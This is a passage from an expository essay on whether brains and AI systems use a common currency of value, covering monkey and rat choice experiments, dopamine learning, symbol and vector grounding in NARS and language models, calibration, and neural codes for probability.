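The best evidence for value-first theories comes from experiments in which monkeys choose between juices. In a 2006 study, the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys varying amounts of two juices and recorded from neurons in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. A monkey's choices reveal its exchange rate between the juices. If a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two of apple, but four of apple to one of grape, and is undecided at three, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple to it.

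*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes three groups of neurons that these experiments identified. *Offer value cells* encode the value of one of the offers, *chosen juice cells* encode which juice the monkey picks, and *chosen value cells* encode the value of the chosen offer. At the exchange rate above, a chosen value cell should respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple, despite the difference in taste and volume, as it would if the brain used a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that brain scans of people have found activity in this region that tracks the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

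An exchange rate between two goods doesn't require a common scale of value, though. A monkey could follow the rule "take apple when there is more than three times as much apple as grape", which compares two amounts without valuing either. Three goods provide a better test. If one drop of grape is worth three of apple and one drop of apple is worth two of water, then on a common scale one drop of grape must be worth six of water, whereas three separate rules could have any three thresholds. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that rats' exchange rates for flavoured food pellets multiply in roughly this way. Comparison-only theories need another explanation for this.

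Recordings show only that neural activity correlates with value. To test whether the activity affects choices, Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues passed electric current through the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that a low current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices predictably, while a high current made choices more variable.

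The prediction depends on how offer value cells work. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, their firing rate changes in proportion to value, but they adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose one group of cells goes from 0 to 20 spikes a second as the offer of grape juice goes from 0 to 2 drops, and another does the same as the offer of apple juice goes from 0 to 10 drops. Two extra spikes a second are equivalent to one drop of apple in the apple cells, but only 0.2 drops of grape in the grape cells, which is worth 0.6 drops of apple. A current that adds two spikes a second to both groups should therefore push the monkey towards apple, the juice with the wider range of values. Ballesta and colleagues say that the earlier stimulation caused a bias that depended on the range, which we would not expect if the current merely distracted the monkeys.

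In their 2022 experiment, Ballesta and colleagues used a much weaker current and showed two monkeys the offers one after the other, so that a monkey could compare them only when the second appeared. Current during the second offer made choices more variable across 42 sessions but did not systematically alter the exchange rate. Current during the first offer did not make choices more variable across 49 sessions. Suppose a monkey takes four drops of apple over one of grape 87% of the time and is undecided at three drops. If the current halved the steepness of its choice curve, the monkey would take the four drops only 72% of the time but would still be undecided at three. They conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex helps to compare values.

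WashU Medicine quotes Padoa-Schioppa making a much broader claim, that the same circuit probably underlies decisions about investments, elections and even whom to marry. Experiments in which monkeys make about 400 juice choices per session are weak evidence about how people choose whom to marry.

### What Hayden and Niv deny

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv questioned the assumption behind this research. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, on one scale that covers food, water, free time and everything else. The scale is *cardinal*, meaning it measures how much better one item is than another as well as which is better. They argue that the brain does not use such numbers by default, but accept that it can calculate them when necessary, for example when two options are very similar. Choosing between an orange and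 a car usually takes no calculation, because a thirsty person wants the orange and a person with somewhere to go needs the car.

They begin their history with the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. There are infinitely many possible endings, and each adds 50 cents to the expected winnings (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4), so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play.

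Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by proposing that the subjective value of money grows with its logarithm. If a player applies this to her winnings alone, the game is worth exactly $2 to her. Bernoulli's idea became the basis of utility theory, but Hayden and Niv point out that a utility curve that fits people's choices in this game must flatten too quickly to fit their other choices. They say rules of thumb more accurately predict what people will pay to play. A player might notice, for instance, that half of all games pay $1 and three-quarters pay no more than $2.

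Rules of thumb can also lead to choices that no set of values could produce. Suppose a tenant takes the cheaper of two flats if their rents differ by more than £50, and otherwise takes the larger one.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 50 m² |
| B | £940 | 60 m² |
| C | £980 | 70 m² |

She prefers B to A and C to B because each is larger, but she prefers A to C because A is £80 cheaper. If each flat had a value, A's would have to be higher than C's, C's higher than B's, and B's higher than A's. Hayden and Niv also cite experiments in which people who could choose what information to see looked at one attribute for every option before moving to the next. Someone working out a total for each option would be more likely to look at the options one at a time.

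If the brain consulted a single value for each item, different ways of measuring that value should agree, but they often do not. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when someone asks for them. On this view, the people who priced the £200 gamble at £60 or £100 made up an answer with the help of the list, rather than misreporting a number they already had. It also implies that people give consistent answers only when the procedure happens to produce the same result each time.

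### Whether the neurons encode value or something similar

Hayden and Niv's main objection to the neural evidence is that many other things are correlated with value. An animal pays more attention to a valuable offer, moves more vigorously to get it and is more surprised to receive it. A neuron that responds to any of these will seem to respond to value.

Neurons that only identify the options could also look like value neurons. A neuron's responses can rank three juices in only six orders. If the order were random, a sixth of the neurons would respond most to the best juice and least to the worst, and another sixth would do the reverse, so a third would appear to track value. Hayden and Niv note that most orbitofrontal neurons show no relationship with value and that some become less active as value rises, which fits this explanation. But the explanation fits Padoa-Schioppa's experiments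 less well, because he varied the amounts, and a cell that only identifies apple juice should not respond more to four drops than to two.

Another problem is that the signals often depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 study, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to an option when the monkey could have something better, and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Such a response seems to result from a comparison, so the brain can't use it to make that comparison. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that many neurons encoded the difference in value between two options once the second had appeared. But Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that some neurons respond to a juice in the same way whichever juice it is paired with.

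Value-first theorists can explain some of the dependence on context as adaptation to the range of values. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range did not change monkeys' preferences, and infers that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. If so, one cell's firing might be ambiguous even though the whole circuit preserved the value. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that the cells encode relative preference. The stimulation experiments do not rule this out, since a current would bias choices whether it strengthened a value or a preference.

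Value and preference are hard to separate even in principle. Researchers can train people to choose an item more often by directing their attention to it, without changing any reward. Hayden and Niv report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with the preference, which suggests the region does not encode economic value. A defender of stored value could answer that the training raised the item's value. But if every change in choice counts as a change in value, the concept of value explains nothing more than the choices do.

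### Dopamine and learning what to do

Neurons that release dopamine provide another signal that resembles value. They respond to the *reward prediction error*, which in its simplest form is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. If the animal expects four drops of juice and gets six, the error is +2. A learner that corrects its prediction by a tenth of the error will expect 4.2 drops next time.

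This signal is also relative. Vlaev and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys saw pictures that predicted one of two volumes of juice. Their dopamine neurons became more active when the picture predicted the larger volume and less active when it predicted the smaller one, and the range of activity stayed the same when the range of volumes changed. The response therefore showed which volume was better, not how much juice to expect.

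An animal can use prediction errors to learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In the *actor–critic* model, which researchers have linked to the brain, one component, the critic, predicts the reward from the situation as a whole, and another, the actor, holds a tendency to perform each action. An action becomes more likely if it brings more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it brings less.

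Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If all four are equally likely at first, the critic learns to predict the average, 2.25 drops. The first two actions yield less than this, so the actor chooses them less often and the prediction rises towards 3. The actor eventually settles on one of the two best actions by chance, and its final tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is a perfect policy, but nobody could tell from these numbers that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

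They cite an experiment in which people seem to have learned in this way. The participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to choose the less punishing one, even though it could bring only punishments and the other could bring only rewards. Someone who had learned the options' values would not do this, but someone who had learned to prefer one option in each pair and avoid the other would. But values measured relative to each pair's average would lead to the same mistake, so the result is evidence only against values that ignore context.

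The actor–critic model still needs a number for reward. An animal that works for both food and water has to put them on one scale before it can calculate a single error. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning assumes a common currency in this sense.

Even the critic's prediction may be several numbers rather than one. Suppose a signal leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. A cell that corrects its prediction equally for good and bad surprises will settle on 5. One that corrects three times as strongly for good surprises will settle on 7.5, and one that does the reverse will settle on 2.5. If 6 drops then arrive, the cells that predicted 2.5 and 5 register a gain, while the cell that predicted 7.5 registers a loss. If the signal always led to 5 drops, all three cells would settle on 5. The spread of predictions therefore distinguishes a variable reward from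 a fixed one with the same average.

In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues reported evidence of such differences between dopamine neurons in mice. If they are right, the brain holds many predictions for one signal, and a chooser who needs a single figure has to construct it from them. This would count against the idea that the brain stores one number, but not against the idea that it represents amounts of reward, since each prediction is an amount.

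### Choosing with the region switched off

If choices depend on values that the orbitofrontal cortex calculates, switching it off should disrupt those choices. Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and their colleagues tested this in rats that chose between different numbers of flavoured pellets by touching a screen. They used a virus to make neurons in this region sensitive to light, then silenced them with a laser while the rats were choosing.

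Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, silenced the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats. This did not change the rats' choices between pellets, but it did stop them from adjusting other behaviour when a food lost its value. In 2018 Gardner and colleagues silenced the inner part in six rats. The average exchange rate between pellets was 1.649 with the laser off and 1.65 with it on, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The same silencing made rats give up sooner when each pellet took more lever presses than the last, so the method was working.

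Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the opposite in mice choosing between juices. Silencing the outer part changed the exchange rates erratically and made the choices more variable. Ballesta and colleagues add that the mice fell back on habits, such as choosing the same juice as last time or always licking on one side. The results may differ because the mice had learned about only one pair of options, while Gardner's rats had long experience with many.

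Other experiments support this explanation. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, found that silencing did disrupt rats' choices when the value of one of the foods had just changed. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* found that monkeys normally shift their choices away from a food after eating their fill of it, but only if area 13, a part of the orbitofrontal cortex, is active while they eat. Silencing area 13 before the meal prevented the shift, while silencing it after the meal, just before the choices, did not.

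Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, gave rats two kinds of new choice. The first offered a familiar pair of foods in new amounts, such as three pellets against eight. The rats chose as consistently as they did with practised amounts, even with the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex silenced, so they had not just memorised a response to each display. The second kind paired two familiar foods for the first time. The rats' preferences shifted over roughly the first 44 trials before settling, and silencing the outer part made the shift larger. After two more days with the same pair, silencing had no effect.

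This is hard to explain with a simple version of either view. A rat that had stored a value for each food should have compared the two correctly right away, and a rat that had only learned which action to take should have failed with new amounts. Gardner and colleagues conclude that rats use an internal model of the foods and have to adjust it for each new pair. A rule such as "take banana when there is more than twice as much of it" would work for any amounts, but only for one pair. The rats' first choices between new pairs were only slightly off, so they seem to have estimated the new exchange rate from what they already knew about each food.

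The null results show that not every choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. Other regions could also calculate values, so the results don't rule out that the brain uses them to choose. Gardner and colleagues favour this idea of several overlapping circuits. Evidence from people is less specific. *Economic and social values in the brain* links apathy, indecision and bad financial choices to poor functioning of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. But permanent damage can affect learning and motivation as well as choice itself.

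### What would separate the views

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies to critics who argue that many routes to action bypass value, that different psychological systems share no currency, and that context effects contradict the theory. He distinguishes a currency the brain uses when deciding from one it uses when learning. This distinction helps with the actor–critic model, where the actor chooses without using a value but the critic needs a common scale to train it. It also narrows the disagreement, since Hayden and Niv deny only that the brain normally looks up a value when it chooses.

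Hayden and Niv propose a test based on addition. Suppose a monkey learns that one picture means 0.1 ml of juice and another means 0.2 ml. If its neurons encode value, then two 0.1 ml pictures that it has never seen together should produce the same activity as the single 0.2 ml picture. If the neurons only identify pictures, the new combination should produce different activity. The activity should also stay the same when researchers change the monkey's preference without changing the reward, for example by repeatedly showing it one picture. As of 2021, they knew of no one who had done the addition test.

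Mixing goods in a single offer would make the test harder to pass. Suppose one drop of grape juice is worth three of apple to a monkey, and each extra drop of the same juice adds the same value. Neurons that encode value should then respond equally to two drops of grape, six drops of apple, and an unfamiliar mix of one drop of grape and three of apple. Neurons that encode volume or taste would respond differently to the three offers.

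An animal's choices could show whether it has learned values or only what to do. After it has practised with the four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops, researchers could remove the two that yield 3. An animal that had learned values would choose 2 drops over 1 on the first trial. An animal whose tendencies had settled at 0, 0, 1 and 0 would have to start learning again.

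## What connects a symbol or a number to the world

A monkey's eyes and tongue connect its value neurons to the juice they respond to. A program like NARS has no such obvious connection between ravens and the 0.9 it stores beside "ravens are black". If someone replaced "raven" with "x17" and "black thing" with "x18" throughout its memory, the program would draw the same inferences and calculate the same numbers. Johnston and Williams, in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, make this point with a program that assesses terrorist threats, whose symbol "nuclear_weapon" has no more meaning for the computer than "waffle_blah" would. The rules of NARS make the 0.9 a measure of evidence, but something else has to connect that evidence to ravens.

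### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. If she already speaks another language, she might eventually work out the meanings from what she knows about languages and the world, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. Harnad thought she could not learn Chinese this way as a first language, even with access to the whole of Chinese literature.

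A program that has only symbols is like the learner with no first language, and adding probabilities does not help it. If each dictionary entry came with a number for how often the definition applies, the learner would know more about how the entries relate to each other, but she still would not know what any of them is about.

Defenders of symbolic AI replied that symbols get meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way, for instance through a camera. Harnad answered that finding the right connection is nearly the whole problem of explaining thought, because a camera does not identify which part of a scene is a horse.

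Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. Seeing horses produces internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, and a person can compare these copies to judge how alike two horses look. But the copies of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys, so another process has to extract the features that reliably separate horses from everything else. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from labelled examples. The word "horse" then refers to whatever has those features. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way can combine them into "zebra" and recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. On this account, "ravens are black, 0.9" is about ravens if the system can pick out ravens and black things when it meets them.

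Harnad limited his claim to models of the mind, so a program that does everything its users want with ungrounded symbols doesn't need to solve the grounding problem. He also accepted that a system that could recognise and describe everything its symbols refer to might still lack the subjective experience of meaning something.

### Concepts that the programmer supplies

In his 2005 exchange with Yudkowsky, Loosemore complained that designers of Bayesian systems overlook the work of linking symbols to things because they do it themselves. They give their programs ready-made concepts, such as "raven", and the programs only have to reason with them. He thought the linking mechanism would turn out to need more intelligence than the reasoning engine.

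Yudkowsky agreed that this was "historically true". He remembered snorting at an imaginary robot that the physicist E. T. Jaynes used to explain probability theory, because the robot came with its hypotheses already made. But he said the link between symbols and things is "readily understandable in Bayesian terms", and pointed out that AIXI, the theoretical agent in his bet, can learn to walk across a room.

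Yudkowsky did not spell out the mechanism in that message, but a small example shows how it could work. Suppose a system has a camera and a microphone but no concept of a raven. Of the first 100 birds it observes, 20 are black, 20 croak, and 18 are black and croak. If colour and call were unrelated, only about four birds should have both traits. The system could instead hypothesise a hidden kind of bird, kind 7, that makes up 22% of the total. Nine in ten members of kind 7 are black, nine in ten croak, and no other birds are black or croak. This hypothesis predicts about 18 birds with both traits, and it makes the full set of observations about 700 trillion times more probable than if colour and call were unrelated. Bayes' rule will favour the hypothesis unless its prior probability was minute. The system then assigns a probability of 0.9 to a bird of kind 7 being black, using a concept that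 nobody gave it.

But a designer still chose blackness and croaking as the features for the system to record. If it started from raw pixels and sound waves, it would have to search an astronomical number of possible kinds for the useful ones, which is the work Loosemore said designers were doing for their programs. AIXI can consider every hypothesis only because it has infinite computing power. It can also cross a room without any internal item that stands for the room. Yudkowsky's reply therefore shows that Bayesian theory can describe how a system comes to fit its surroundings, but the theory does not make that fit easier for a real machine to achieve.

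### Meaning from experience in NARS

Harnad, Loosemore and Yudkowsky all assumed that grounding links a symbol to a thing. Wang does not think meaning depends on this link. In the standard semantics of logic, an interpreter assigns an object to each word. Wang objects that this gives the words a meaning for the interpreter but not for the program, which has no access to the assignment.

Pei Wang defines the meaning of a term in NARS as its relations with other terms in the system's own experience. "Bird" has no meaning in NARS until the word appears in its input. A first statement, such as "birds are animals", gives the term some meaning, and each later statement about birds adds to it. The meaning also shifts with the task, because NARS never has time to use everything it has stored about birds.

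Truth values also come from experience, though less directly than they seem to. If NARS gives the statement "ravens are black" a frequency of 9/10 and a confidence of 10/11, its belief is as strong as if it had tested the statement ten times in ideal conditions and confirmed it nine times. NARS may never have run such tests, since a user could have typed in the numbers or NARS could have derived them from other statements. Wang compares the ideal tests to a measuring stick, which people also use to measure things that are not like sticks.

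Wang answers Harnad that a dictionary defines words by other words, whereas NARS relates terms to each other through its dealings with an environment. The relation "is a kind of" is also built into the system, so NARS understands part of a sentence even when both of its terms are new. Wang accepts that human words also draw on sight and movement, but he thinks a program whose only input is text still has real experience, just less of it. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he argues that older symbolic programs lacked grounding because their behaviour hardly depended on their experience, not because they lacked a body.

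This explains why the 0.9 in NARS is not arbitrary, since different experience would have produced a different number, but not why the number is about ravens. Suppose someone sends NARS 999 reports of white swans, each labeled a raven. NARS will conclude that ravens are white, with a confidence of 0.999. Wang allows that someone who controls the system's experience can make it firmly believe something false, but he says it is false only to an observer who knows more. He expects that talking to others would gradually lead the system to use "raven" as they do. Until then, anyone who consulted NARS about real ravens would get the wrong answer.

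### Comparing systems by degree

Johnston and Williams sort systems into six classes by how much of their contents must have a real-world meaning, rather than asking only whether a system is grounded. The table lists the classes from the strictest requirement to the loosest, and each class includes all the systems in the classes above it.

| What must have a real-world meaning | Example |
|---|---|
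| Every symbol, whatever the context | A typical database, or the control variables of an industrial robot |
| Every unit that the rules manipulate, though its meaning may depend on context | Cyc, a large hand-built store of common knowledge |
| Single units, or groups of units that resemble what they stand for | A system that reasons with pictures as well as symbols |
| Single units, or groups of units in any form | A network trained to classify faces |
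| Nothing in particular | A simple robot that reacts to its sensors without a model of the world |
| Nothing in particular, and the environment takes part in the reasoning | A robot that solves a problem by building a prototype |

A group of units resembles its meaning if a small change to one makes a small change to the other. Changing a few pixels in a picture of a raven gives a picture of a slightly different raven, but changing one letter of "raven" can give "haven", which has an unrelated meaning. In these terms, Harnad claimed in 1990 that no system in the second class can be intelligent but that some in the third can. Johnston and Williams suspect, but have not proved, that each class can solve problems that the one above it cannot.

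They also leave open what counts as a real-world meaning. If "whatever situations produce this symbol" counted, every symbol would have such a meaning and the problem would disappear.

The classes measure how far people can interpret a system, not how closely it is connected to the world. An industrial robot's distance reading and a figure a clerk typed into a database both belong to the first class, but only the robot's reading changes when the object in front of the robot moves.

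### The vector grounding problem

Language models belong further down the table. They represent each piece of text as a *vector*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so a vector is not an arbitrary label like "x17". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether such vectors can be about anything outside language. They call this *referential* grounding, and distinguish it from connections to the senses and from connections among words. They are not asking whether models understand language or have minds.

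The arrangement of the vectors often matches the world, which is one reason to think that they might refer to things. When researchers showed the language model GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, it could produce good codes for colour words that were not in the examples. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) attributes any grounding that models have to relations of this kind, which people leave in language when they talk about things and which training turns into stable numerical relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a match is not enough for reference, because matches are too easy to find. For example, three vectors in a row fit small, medium and large as well as they fit red, orange and yellow.

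The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have been selected, by evolution, learning or training, because it carries that information. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Language models learn about the world from what people write, which the paper treats as one more step in passing the information along.

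The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task about text. But developers usually train chatbots further by having people rank their answers, partly for truthfulness. Suppose a pattern of activity in a model carries information about the colour of birds, and this training preserves it because it helps the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière would then say that the pattern has the function of tracking the colour of birds, and that the model misrepresents birds when the pattern is wrong. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in a game such as Othello, where tracking the board helps a network predict the next move.

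Their theory has the odd consequence that seeing is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, can choose the right caption for a photograph of a raven, but they argue that it lacks referential grounding because its training didn't give it the function of representing the world accurately. This line is hard to draw, since a caption is a person's judgement about what a photograph shows, much as a ranking is a person's judgement about whether an answer is true.

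### Objections to grounding through text

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that this further training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs instead of the world. If all the raters believed that white ravens do not exist, a model would get higher rankings by agreeing with them. The developers may have told the raters to reward truth, but the training uses only the rankings they give.

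The objection is weaker when success does not depend on anyone's opinion, as when a robot either picks up a cup or drops it. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer models for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

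In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad responded to the 2023 version of the paper. He agrees that most words can get their meaning indirectly, through other words. He and his colleagues had found that someone who knew roughly 1,000 suitable words could learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. But she must have grounded those 1,000 directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things they refer to. Blind people can learn about colours from sighted people because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. A model that has only text has not grounded any, so however much people tell it, it can only connect words to other words. Harnad does not think vectors change this, because a computer manipulates their numbers without regard to what they mean, as it does with other symbols.

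The uranium example is less persuasive because someone who has never seen uranium has usually handled other metals. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from people in depending completely on human reports, but they do not think this prevents the models' states from referring to things.

The two sides also apply different tests. Harnad asks what a system can do with the things its words refer to, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask why it has its internal states. A text-only chatbot can pass Coelho Mollo and Millière's test despite failing Harnad's. CLIP fails their test, but it meets part of Harnad's because it can recognise a raven. Harnad's objection covers fewer systems than it did in 2023, because many models now take in images and some control robots.

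Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, doubts that any theory of this kind can solve the problem, because language can only describe grounding, not produce it. That is true, but a description of grounding can still be correct, just as a description of digestion can be correct without digesting anything.

### Four sources for a number

Even if "raven" refers to ravens, the 0.9 beside "ravens are black" needs its own connection to the world. If an ornithologist typed it in, her memory and judgement connect it to ravens, and the number is only as reliable as they are. The program would treat a 0.9 that a student typed carelessly in the same way.

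Counting connects a number to the world in a way that other people can check, because they can ask which ravens someone counted. But the count depends on what qualifies as evidence. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that in standard logic, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green shirt fits the second statement, so it seems to support the first. Wang avoids this result by counting different evidence for each statement. Suppose NARS has met ten ravens, nine of them black, and 1,000 green shirts. The shirts don't count as evidence for or against "ravens are black", so its frequency is 0.9. For "non-black things are non-ravens", the 1,000 shirts count in favour and the one non-black raven counts against, so its frequency is 0.999.

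A network can learn a probability from outcomes without counting them, as the perceptron did when it learned how often food followed a signal. A network trained to predict birds' colours from their outlines could learn to give a 0.9 probability of black to outlines that belong to black birds nine times in ten. This connects the number to the birds in the training examples, but the network keeps no list of them, so nobody can trace the 0.9 back to particular birds. The 0.9 may also be wrong in a place where the birds are different.

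*Calibration* compares stated probabilities with what happens, wherever the numbers came from. If about 90% of the statements a system gave a probability of 0.9 prove true, the system is well calibrated at that level. An expert's guesses can pass this test even when a careful count fails it because the ravens counted were unusual. Unlike the other three sources, calibration starts with existing numbers. It provides evidence of whether they are connected to events, and people can use the results to correct them.

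Calibration is only partial evidence that a system's probabilities are connected to the world, because it tests them in groups. If 20% of the birds in a region are ravens, a program with its camera switched off can give every bird a 0.2 probability of being a raven and be perfectly calibrated. Errors within a group can also cancel out. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.9 to 100 statements, 50 from a source that is always right and 50 from a source that is right 80% of the time. About 90 of the statements will be true, although the right probability is 1 for statements from the first source and 0.8 for those from the second.

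### A calibrated number for a misread concept

Calibration also cannot show that people have understood which concept a number belongs to. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's internal states may not match human concepts, because the model may track whatever features help it predict text or earn rewards.

Suppose a valley has 1,000 birds, including 90 black ravens and 10 white ones. The only large black birds there are the black ravens and 10 crows. A network has an output that its users call "raven", which is 0.9 for every large black bird and 0.01 for every other bird. Of the 100 birds that get 0.9, 90 are ravens, and of the 900 that get 0.01, 10 are ravens. The output is therefore well calibrated as a probability that a bird is a raven, although it actually detects large black birds.

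A user who wants to know how many ravens are black might check the colour of every bird that the network gives 0.9. All 100 are black, so she would conclude that every raven is black, when only 90% are. On an island where only 20 of the 100 large black birds are ravens, the network would still give all 100 a 0.9. She could not have foreseen either mistake from the network's calibration in the valley, but she could have by checking its answers for the ten white ravens.

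## Whether brains represent probabilities

People and other animals often behave as though they know how far to trust each of their senses. Suppose a woman judges the width of a block by looking at it while she holds it. She estimates 60 mm by sight and 57 mm by touch. The variance of her errors (their average square) is 1 for sight and 2 for touch. Bayes' rule weights each estimate by 1 divided by its variance, so sight counts twice as much as touch and the best combined estimate is 59 mm. Its variance is 0.67, lower than that of either sense alone.

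Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, review experiments in which people combine two senses almost this well. They point out that the classic experiments required little generalisation, because the participants had everyday practice with the same pairs of senses. The woman might simply have a habit of counting sight twice. If the variance of sight rose to 4 at dusk, she should count touch twice instead. With her old weights, the variance of her estimate would be 2, no better than touch alone. Fixed habits can't explain the results of harder experiments. For example, people have nearly optimally combined two sources of information they had never combined before, and have adjusted their eye movements nearly optimally to very different lighting in a visual search.

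### Rahnev's objection

In *The Bayesian brain*, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev asks whether such results support more than the claim that the brain behaves as if it were Bayesian. What he calls the realist claim is that the brain actually contains a prior and a model of how the world produces sensations, and combines them using Bayes' rule. He finds no direct evidence for this. Its defenders usually cite good performance as evidence, but he replies that researchers find suboptimal behaviour at least as often, and that a non-Bayesian algorithm can also produce optimal behaviour.

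His second reply is stronger. Errors are weak evidence against the realist claim, because a mind that estimates probabilities from a few samples also makes errors. But the woman at dusk could do well by following the rule "trust your eyes less when the light is poor", which involves no probability.

*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) accepts that a single task cannot distinguish such a rule from a real probability, and proposes using many tasks. The rule about poor light would not help with a block behind frosted glass or at the edge of vision. A brain that kept a single measure of its uncertainty about the width, whatever the source, could handle all of these cases. Each new task that people handle as if using the same distribution therefore eliminates more rules of thumb. Koblinger and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind. People still reported their uncertainty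 reliably when experimenters made a task harder in several ways at once, such as by adding items and lowering their contrast.

Rahnev also doubts that exact Bayesian calculation is feasible. The brain's response to a tilted bar depends on the bar's colour and size, the lighting, the person's alertness and much else. To infer the tilt exactly, the brain would have to average over every combination of these. This is a good argument against exact calculation, but the main theories of how neurons represent probabilities assume that the brain approximates the calculation.

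*How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, written jointly by supporters of rival theories, sets two conditions for a pattern of neural activity to represent a probability distribution. There must be a mapping from patterns to distributions, and what the brain does next must follow the rules of probability under that mapping. The second condition resembles Rosa's requirement that a stored 0.9 function as a measure of uncertainty. Behaviour alone cannot establish the mapping, so researchers also need to examine neurons.

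### Three ways neurons could encode uncertainty

A neuron could encode the *log odds* of a single statement. For example, a listener might be judging whether a bird is on the left or the right. A neuron fires 20 spikes a second when the two are equally likely, and 5 more for every tenfold increase in the odds of "left". At 25 spikes a second the odds are 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91, and at 15 they are 1 to 10, a probability of 0.09. This code makes it easy to combine independent evidence, because the neuron only has to add. If a call and a glimpse each favour "left" by 10 to 1, each adds 5 spikes a second, and the rate rises from 20 to 30, which means odds of 100 to 1.

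A group of neurons could encode a whole distribution at once. In a *probabilistic population code*, the logarithms of the probabilities are weighted sums of the neurons' activity. Suppose the bird is equally likely beforehand to be on the left, in the centre or on the right. Each direction has its own neuron, and each spike from that neuron doubles the odds of its direction against the other two.

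| Spikes (left, centre, right) | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Doubling every neuron's spikes makes the distribution narrower, so stronger activity means more confidence. If hearing produces the pattern in the first row and sight produces 0, 2, 0, the brain only has to add the spikes to combine them, as the last row shows.

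This code makes it harder to ignore irrelevant variables. A listener who wants to know where the bird is, whatever its species, has to add up probabilities across species, but adding spikes multiplies probabilities. A *distributed distributional code* makes this addition easier. Each neuron has a normal firing rate for each direction, and when the direction is uncertain, the neuron fires at the average of those rates, weighted by probability. A neuron that fires 20 spikes for left, 10 for centre and 0 for right would fire about 16 for the distribution in the first row. Ten spikes from this neuron alone could mean "certainly centre" or "left or right, equally likely", but a second neuron that responds only to centre would distinguish the two.

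In a *sampling code*, the neurons represent one possibility at each moment. For the first row of the table, they would represent a bird on the left in about 73 of every 100 moments, in the centre in 18 and on the right in 9. This is a neural version of the sampling that psychologists use to explain errors in people's verbal judgements of probability. The uncertainty appears only over time, so if a circuit samples just three moments, there is a 38% chance that all three will be "left" and show no uncertainty.

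### Monkeys that added up evidence

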